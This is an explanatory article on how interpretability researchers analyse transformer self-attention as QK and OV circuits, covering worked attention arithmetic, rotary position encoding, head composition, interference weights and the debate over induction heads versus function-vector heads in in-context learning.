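# How researchers study self-attention as a circuit inside transformer models

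## How self-attention works and how it is written as a circuit

Self-attention moves information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Training sets the millions or billions of numbers in such a network, but nobody writes down what the finished network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out after training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

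"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" regrouped the standard equations of attention without changing what the model computes. The standard form suits fast hardware, while the regrouped form makes it easier to see where each part of an attention layer reads from and what it moves from there. Most later work on attention uses the regrouped form.

### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". The model then looks up each token's column in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column of numbers per vocabulary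 entry.

From then on every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. A transformer is a stack of layers, each made of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Both compute something from the residual stream and add the result back in:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. These scores, called logits, are then converted into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is a sum, and so are the logits. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as $W_U$ times the original embedding, plus $W_U$ times the output of each attention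 head, plus $W_U$ times the output of each MLP. Researchers can therefore measure how much each component contributed directly to a given token's logit.

The MLP processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. The MLP expands the vector at each position (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a nonlinear function to each entry and shrinks the result back to its original size. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A transformer with no layers, just $W_U W_E$, could learn only which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

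The residual stream is hard to study directly. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. Many neurons also share the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLPs below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them communicate with later layers through it. These difficulties are one reason to study the matrices that read from the stream and write to it.

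### One head, step by step

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Most of the small models in Elhage and colleagues' paper have 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ of 64. In each head, the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn a vector of 768 numbers into one of 64, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns 64 numbers back into 768.

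Call the position that receives information $d$, for destination, and a position that might supply it $s$, for source. The head computes a query at the destination and a key at every source, and takes their dot product:

$$q_d = W_Q x_d, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad \text{score}_{ds} = \frac{q_d^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

For example, suppose $d_{\text{head}}$ is 4 and the head is computing attention for the third token of a text. That token's query is $(2,0,0,0)$, and the keys of the first three tokens are $(2,0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives attention scores of 2, 1 and 0.

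The division is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so at 64 dimensions a typical dot product has a magnitude of around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products this large push the next step, the softmax, into a region where its gradients are almost zero and the model stops learning.

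The head applies a causal mask before the softmax. A model that learns by predicting the next token must not have access to that token, so the head sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. If a fourth token would have scored 3, its score becomes $-\infty$ and the softmax gives it a weight of zero.

The softmax then raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. Here $e^2 = 7.389$, $e^1 = 2.718$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are

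$$\frac{7.389}{11.107} = 0.665, \qquad \frac{2.718}{11.107} = 0.245, \qquad \frac{1}{11.107} = 0.090$$

These weights are one row of the attention pattern. Without the mask, the fourth token would have received 0.644 of the total weight. Without the division by 2, the three weights would have been 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, much more concentrated on one token.

Last, the head mixes the values $v_s = W_V x_s$ in these proportions. Give the three tokens two-number values to keep the arithmetic short, say $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The mixture is

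$$0.665\,(1,0) + 0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(1,1) = (0.755,\ 0.335)$$

Then $W_O$ stretches this mixture back to the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in at the destination.

Attention patterns are easy to misread. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores for the same destination. The weights must also sum to 1, even when there is nothing useful to fetch. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the value vector it multiplies may be tiny. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues often plot each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector.

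### The same head as two circuits

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

$$\text{score}_{ds} = \frac{x_d^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Researchers usually absorb the constant into the weights and write $x_d^\top W_{QK} x_s$. The output simplifies in a similar way. $W_O$ is linear, so applying it to the mixture is the same as applying it to each value and mixing afterwards:

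$$h_d = W_O \sum_s A_{ds} W_V x_s = \sum_s A_{ds}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

where $A_{ds}$ is the weight from the attention pattern. The part of the head that $W_{QK}$ summarises is the QK circuit, and it settles where the head reads. The OV circuit, which $W_{OV}$ summarises, settles what the head adds to the destination once it reads from a given source. Queries, keys and values have dropped out of the description.

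The score is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_d$ and $x_s$ when the other is fixed. So if both vectors are sums of parts, the score is a sum over every pairing of a destination part with a source part. Suppose, for example, that $W_{QK} = c\,a b^\top$, where $a$ is a direction in the residual stream that marks verbs, $b$ is one that marks nouns, and $c$ is a positive number. Then the score is $c\,(a \cdot x_d)(b \cdot x_s)$, which is large when the destination is a verb and the source is a noun. If $W_{OV} = u w^\top$, where $w$ marks plurals, the head "reads" how plural the noun is by computing $w \cdot x_s$, and "writes" the result at the verb by adding a vector along $u$ in proportion to it. In a trained head, these matrices are sums of many such terms.

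The rank of a head's matrices limits how many directions the head can read and write. In the 12-head models, $W_{QK}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but each score is computed from vectors of 64 numbers, so the matrix has rank at most 64. The same limit holds for $W_{OV}$, so at least 704 of the 768 independent directions at a source have no effect on what the head moves. Because each head uses so few directions, different heads can easily write to separate parts of the residual stream without interfering with each other.

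The products are also better defined than the individual matrices. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_K$ with $M W_K$ and $W_Q$ with $(M^{-1})^\top W_Q$ leaves every score unchanged, because $M^{-1}$ and $M$ cancel in the product. The same kind of change can be made to $W_V$ and $W_O$ without affecting their product. An individual entry in a query vector, such as the seventeenth, therefore has no fixed meaning. Morrow (2026) calculates in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that $1/(2H)$ of the query and key weights are redundant in this sense in a layer with $H$ heads, or 1/24 with 12 heads.

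A training experiment also supports this. In *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski (2025) fixed the layer-wide query matrix at the identity, so the model learned no query weights. With an adjusted scaling factor, their 117-million-parameter model matched an ordinary one with 124 million parameters. The cancellation above does not justify this change by itself, because the change also relies on other layers adapting. The proofs behind it assume simplified transformers, and the experiments used only small models.

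Splitting a head into QK and OV circuits also shows what a single head can't do. In a one-layer model without MLPs, multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices into the two circuits gives two token-to-token tables. $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ describes where each token attends, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ describes how each source token affects the logits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched them for large entries and found heads that complete phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In these heads, the QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token, the same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, a kind of error they often saw.

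#### Heads add up, and a fixed pattern makes the layer linear

Vaswani and colleagues described an attention layer differently: stack the mixtures from all the heads into one long vector and multiply by one large output matrix. Cutting that large matrix into one block per head shows that the result is a plain sum,

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

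where $r^i$ is the mixture from head $i$. Heads in the same layer don't see each other's output, so one can study a head, or delete it, as a separate term.

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in this kind of head. Elhage and colleagues propose running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each $A_{ds}$ is a constant, so the layer's output is a fixed linear function of its input. In a model without MLPs, the logits also become a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can trace each contribution exactly. This method can explain what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to those positions.

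Normalisation complicates this slightly. Before each attention layer and MLP, a modern transformer rescales the residual vector to a standard size. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual workaround. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned weights are linear operations, so researchers can fold them into the neighbouring matrices. The only remaining step is division by a single number that depends on the vector. If that number is also held fixed, the layer is linear again. Some recent models also normalise the queries and keys, so their attention score is bilinear only up to two more factors of this kind.

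In many current models, heads also share matrices, which saves memory. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) describes the common variants. In grouped-query attention, several heads use the same keys and values, and in multi-query attention, all heads do. Each head keeps its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, so it still has its own $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, but heads in a group read the same 64 or so directions from the source token.

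### Position

$x_d^\top W_{QK} x_s$ depends on the distance between the two tokens only if the vectors already encode position. The original transformer encoded position by adding sine and cosine values to each embedding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that most current language models use rotary position encoding instead. This method leaves the embeddings unchanged.

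Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced the method. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R_i$ for the combined rotation at position $i$. The query becomes $R_d W_Q x_d$ and the key $R_s W_K x_s$. Turning back by $d$ steps and forward by $s$ steps is the same as turning by $s-d$ steps, so $R_d^\top R_s = R_{s-d}$ and

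$$\text{score}_{ds} = \frac{x_d^\top W_Q^\top R_{s-d} W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Position affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Each pair of dimensions rotates at a different speed. The fastest pair rotates one radian per token, so a query and a key that point the same way in that plane before rotation are still aligned at distance 0 but point in nearly opposite directions at distance 3, where the cosine is −0.99. With 64 dimensions, the slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens to complete a full turn, so for most purposes distance has little effect on it. A head that reads mainly from the previous token can use the fast pairs, while a head that attends to a kind of word anywhere in the text can use the slow ones.

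In a rotary model, a head therefore has a separate $W_{QK}$ for each distance, $W_Q^\top R_{s-d} W_K$. Multiplying out $W_Q^\top W_K$ alone gives only the head's preferences at distance zero. *RoVE* (2026), which proposes rotating the values too, notes that $W_{OV}$ remains one fixed matrix under the standard method. Rotation also removes most of the freedom to transform queries and keys without changing the attention scores. The matrix $M$ from earlier still cancels only if it commutes with every rotation, which by Morrow's count cuts the free choices per head from $d_{\text{head}}^2$ to $d_{\text{head}}$, or from 4,096 to 64 when $d_{\text{head}} = 64$. An individual pair of query numbers is therefore meaningful in a rotary model, because it belongs to one speed of rotation.

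### How heads build on one another

Heads in different layers interact through the residual stream. Suppose an earlier head, head 1, has added a vector $y$ at every position, where $y_s = \sum_t A^1_{st} W^1_{OV} x_t$. A later head, head 2, receives $x + y$, and its score expands into four terms:

$$(x_d + y_d)^\top W^2_{QK} (x_s + y_s) = x_d^\top W^2_{QK} x_s + y_d^\top W^2_{QK} x_s + x_d^\top W^2_{QK} y_s + y_d^\top W^2_{QK} y_s$$

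The second term is query composition, in which head 1's output at the destination changes head 2's query. The third is key composition, in which head 1's output at a source changes how well that source matches head 2's query. For example, if head 1 records the previous token at each position, head 2 can attend to a position based on the token before it. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, work this way. The last term combines query and key composition.

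In value composition, the earlier head changes the information that the later head moves but not the later head's attention pattern. Its contribution is $W^2_{OV} y_s$, and when both patterns are held fixed, the two heads behave like a single head with pattern $A^2 A^1$ and matrix $W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each read the previous token form a virtual head that reads two tokens back. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head this way, because the earlier head's output affects the later head through a softmax.

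Elhage and colleagues estimate the amount of composition from the weights alone. For key composition they compute

$$\frac{\lVert W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^2_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and subtract what random matrices of the same shape would give. For query composition they transpose $W^2_{QK}$, and for value composition they put $W^2_{OV}$ in its place. In a two-layer model they first reported significant key composition with a single earlier head and almost nothing else. They later found a bug in the library behind that figure. The corrected version keeps the main result but adds a second earlier head, one that reads from the last several tokens, on which two of the later heads also depend. Even computed correctly, the measure shows only that two heads are able to interact. Whether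 they do on a given text depends on where they read and what is in the stream.

Composition gives "circuit" a second, wider meaning. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) draws the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, connected wherever one node's output can reach another's input, even across many layers. A circuit in this sense is a small part of the graph that is responsible for some behaviour. The QK and OV circuits are the two halves of a single attention head, which is one node in the graph.

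### Ablation, features and sparse autoencoders

The equations show which interactions are possible. To find out which ones matter, researchers intervene on a running model. The basic intervention is ablation, in which they set a component's output to zero, or replace it with its average or with a value from an unrelated text, and see how the predictions change. Activation patching similarly replaces the output, but with a value from a run on another chosen prompt.

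Elhage and colleagues used ablation to check whether virtual heads, which are paths through two heads in a row, mattered in their two-layer model. They recorded all the attention patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns forced. In this run they saved every head's output but replaced it with zero, leaving only the direct path from embedding to logits. In the next run they replaced each head's new output with the saved one, which allowed paths through one head but not through two. The differences in prediction error between runs measured how much each kind of path contributed. Virtual heads added little. This shows only that value composition contributed little, because forcing the patterns keeps the effects of any query or key composition.

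It is also difficult to say what the vectors contain. Researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for something a person can describe, like the verb and noun directions in the invented head above. Single coordinates seldom work as features. Zhang and colleagues give the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

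A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers freeze the language model, collect its internal vectors over a large body of text, and train the SAE to rewrite each one as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, the $f_j$ are learned directions, and each $a_j$ is the strength of one feature. There are far more of these directions than entries in $x$. Training rewards an accurate copy of $x$ and penalises using many features at once, so most $a_j$ are zero on any given token. Someone then has to read the texts on which a feature is strong and decide what it stands for. The copy is never exact, and the part the SAE fails to reproduce remains in the model's computation without being accounted for by any feature.

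## How induction heads continue a repeated pattern

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If the current token has occurred earlier, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's logit. In a text that contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again, the head makes "Potter" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small two-layer models without MLPs. Their one-layer models had none and reused earlier text in a cruder way.

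### What one layer can learn

To see what a one-layer model has learned, Elhage and colleagues multiply out its layers, a step they call path expansion. Without an MLP, a token can affect the logits only directly, through the residual stream, or by way of a single head. Let $t_s$ be a column with a 1 in the row for the token at position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\text{logits}_d = W_U W_E\, t_d + \sum_h \sum_{s \le d} A^h_{ds}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_s$$

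A model with 12 heads has 13 paths: the direct path, $W_U W_E$, and one through each head. A head's path depends on its two token-to-token tables, the QK table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ and the OV table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$.

Each head's path links an earlier token A, the current token B and a possible next token C. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, written "A … B C", because any number of tokens can stand between A and B. In one of their examples, "Israel … K" is followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

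A head can't set the strength of each skip-trigram separately, because its effect is roughly a product, $f_1(A,B)\, f_2(A,C)$, with one factor from each table. With a vocabulary of 50,000, setting every strength freely for a given A would take 2.5 billion numbers, but the head has only 100,000. This restriction causes errors such as "keep … in bay". The direct path could partly correct this error by making "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep".

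Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. Their OV tables make a token raise its own logit, and their QK tables restrict this to places where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy a word that is split into tokens differently the second time. Such a head attends from the "R" of a split "Ralph" to the earlier one-token " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

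The tables are too large to check by eye, so Elhage and colleagues summarise each OV table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination tend to raise each other's logits. For example, a combination might contrast singular with plural words, so that words in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies tokens. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads, which matched what they found by inspecting the weights.

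The test can mislead, though. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each column gives the effects of one source token. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Elhage and colleagues treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not as proof.

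### Large weights can be side effects

Picking out skip-trigrams from a table assumes that its large entries matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this assumption in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Their model has an MLP, so they also trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

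All of these weights pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training can't adjust them separately. Strengthening one connection can also strengthen an unrelated one. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Each of the three paths to the logits, taken as a whole, also gives its highest score to a wrong token: " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

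To sort useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measure two things. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. (Loss is the model's average prediction error, in units called nats.) Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads straight to the logit of token $j$, this is

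$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the source, which is 1 when the source is a token that is present, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$. The average runs over the training text. If other paths hold $p_j$ down at 0.0001, a weight is about 1,600 times less effective than a weight of the same size towards a token with probability 0.2. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". "E" ranks second by effectiveness, after "T".

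A weight's size sometimes indicates whether it helps. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights help. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and these are ineffective or harmful. Effectiveness is a better indicator than size, but weights in its middle range include both helpful and harmful ones.

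When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The whole model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of uniform guessing. Most of the virtual weights can therefore be removed, but that still leaves tens of millions for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half the weights in a random sample also helped at least slightly on average. The researchers suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that better units would require far fewer weights.

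A large entry in a skip-trigram table is therefore a guess about what the head does, which researchers need to check against real text. The problem doesn't come from a poor choice of features either, since the "utions" weight connects one token directly to another.

### Why one layer can't do induction

In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on the token and perhaps its position. When the current token is "Harry", a head gives an earlier "Potter" the same attention score whether it followed "Harry" or "Beatrix", apart from any effect of distance. The head can still learn the skip-trigram "Potter … Harry Potter" if the pair is common in training, but this won't help with a name the model has never seen.

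The head has to read from "Potter" rather than the earlier "Harry", because the causal mask keeps information about later tokens out of the "Harry" position, however many layers the model has. Before the head can do this, the model must record at the "Potter" position that the previous token was "Harry".

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. The proof treats the model as two parties exchanging messages, where one knows the tokens that the model might have to copy and the other knows where the match is. In a single layer, the first party's tokens enter each head as a sum that doesn't depend on where the match is, so that sum must carry enough information for every possible answer.

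A transformer with two layers and one head in each can continue a repeated pattern. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough for rules that match the last $k$ tokens instead of just one, for any $k$.

### "Harry Potter … Harry" in two layers

The first layer needs a previous-token head, one that puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one. At every position $s$ it writes $W^1_{OV}\, x_{s-1}$, where the superscript gives the layer. After the first layer, the residual stream at "Potter" therefore holds

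$$x_{\text{Potter}} + W^1_{OV}\, x_{\text{Harry}}$$

The same thing happens at every other position, so each token now carries a record of its predecessor.

The second layer contains the induction head. When the text reaches "Harry" again, at position $d$, this head scores each earlier position $s$. Leaving out what the first layer wrote at $d$, the score is

$$x_d^\top W^2_{QK}\big(x_s + W^1_{OV} x_{s-1}\big) = x_d^\top W^2_{QK}\, x_s + x_d^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, x_{s-1}$$

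The last term compares the current token with the token before $s$, so at "Potter" it compares "Harry" with "Harry". For this to work with any pair of words, the table $W_E^\top W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV} W_E$ must give high scores when the two tokens are the same. This is the key composition that Elhage and colleagues measured in their two-layer model.

The match also has to score far enough above the other positions to receive most of the weight after the softmax. Suppose the head can attend to 100 positions, the match scores 8 and the other 99 score 0. Then "Potter" receives $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or 97% of the weight. If the match scored only 4, it would receive 36%.

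The head then copies "Potter". $W^2_{OV}$ reads "Potter" from $x_{\text{Potter}}$, which is still in the stream beside the record of "Harry", and the OV table $W_U W^2_{OV} W_E$ raises the logit of "Potter". If the text continues with "Potter", the same steps find the token that followed "Potter" last time, so the head can repeat a long passage one token at a time. When there is no earlier match, the head attends mainly to the first token of the text and writes almost nothing.

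Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together can't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also applied the eigenvalue test to both halves of each head. In every induction head, the matching table and the copying table had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. They had picked these heads partly for their strong key composition, but strong composition alone does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the test was not circular.

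Attention patterns alone show where the induction head attends, but not that its attention depends on a previous-token head in the layer below. That head's own pattern has no obvious connection with repetition.

Models can also form induction heads in a second way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence for it in OpenAI's GPT-2, which adds position information to its embeddings. An earlier head attends from the second "Harry" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head uses query composition to shift that position forward by one, so it attends to "Potter". Rotary models, and others that keep position out of the residual stream, can't use this method directly.

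### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed more broadly that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens better late in a text than early on, and they measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines the heads by their behaviour, because MLPs make it hard to trace induction through the weights of a large model. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token the last time it appeared, and raise that token's logit. The paper applies this definition to 34 models over the course of training and reports more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads.

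Models with at least two layers went through an abrupt change early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before this change, the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens differed by less than 0.15 nats. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

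The changes in individual predictions also match what an induction head would produce. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting "leys" in later mentions of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Still, two things can appear together without one causing the other. Perhaps this is when models first learn to combine heads across layers at all, and induction is only one of several abilities that follow. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key before it:

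$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own $\alpha$. The key for "Potter" now includes part of the key for "Harry" without needing an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also went through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models reached it sooner. So being able to match on the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in small models, though this doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large ones.

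Ablation gave the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The effect was also clear in small models with MLPs, but there it is harder to say how much of the total the heads account for, since MLPs and heads can work together. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale series, which ran up to 13 billion parameters. They rated their own evidence as follows:

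| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

In a 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract things. One attended from words in a sentence to the matching words of its translation in another language. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the types of the two words. From each colon, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same types of words. Perhaps these heads apply the same rule to similar tokens instead of identical ones. But a few examples don't show how much in-context learning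 such heads are responsible for.

A later experiment repeated the small-model result under tighter control. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a two-layer model whose loss dropped suddenly just as its induction heads formed, after which it reached 99.99% accuracy on an in-context task. To isolate the second layer, the researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly to the output, possibly through skip-trigrams.

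### Function-vector heads

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Copying solves only some of these tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt for the model to complete. The answer, "Cairo", isn't in the prompt, so a head that only copies earlier tokens can't supply it.

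Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate for such tasks, function-vector (FV) heads. These write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the capital". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts for that task. The head's FV score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer:

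$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average output of head $a$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the probability of the correct answer $y$.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" compares induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, which encode the task shown by the examples in a prompt. The study scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on both measures and compared the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was only 5–15%. But the scores were related: a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head had an FV score that ranked similarly high.

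This relation could distort an ablation experiment, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some FV heads, which carry task vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without accounting for this overlap, few-shot accuracy fell, though less than when they removed the top FV heads. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of heads from the other group. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still lowered it badly, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

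The result was different when in-context learning was measured as Olsson and colleagues did, by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector (FV) heads did. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

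*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in a standard model, a model that gained layers during training and a model that uses its layers repeatedly. It also suggests why the measures disagree. After the first few tokens, the harm to prediction from removing FV heads soon levels off, while the harm from removing induction heads keeps growing through the text. Olsson and colleagues' measure takes the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it can miss much of what FV heads do, because removing them raises the loss by about the same amount at both.

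Yin and Steinhardt's result is strong evidence against the idea that copying heads carry out most few-shot learning in trained models of this size, but weaker evidence that induction plays no part. The FV heads they spared had fairly high induction scores, so some matching and copying may have survived the ablation. Removing a head after training also can't show whether the model needed it earlier to learn something else.

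Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, a family released with checkpoints from throughout training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector (FV) heads around step 16,000. Many of the later FV heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more general FV mechanism. They also consider that the changing heads may do both jobs, but in that case removing FV heads with low induction scores should have less effect than it did in the ablations. Neither idea fully explains the FV heads that never had high induction scores. Removing induction heads during training would test the stepping-stone idea more directly, but they leave that to future work.

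### When the heads form, and whether they last

Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards. The heads themselves also change, so other mechanisms are not simply building on a stable set of early heads.

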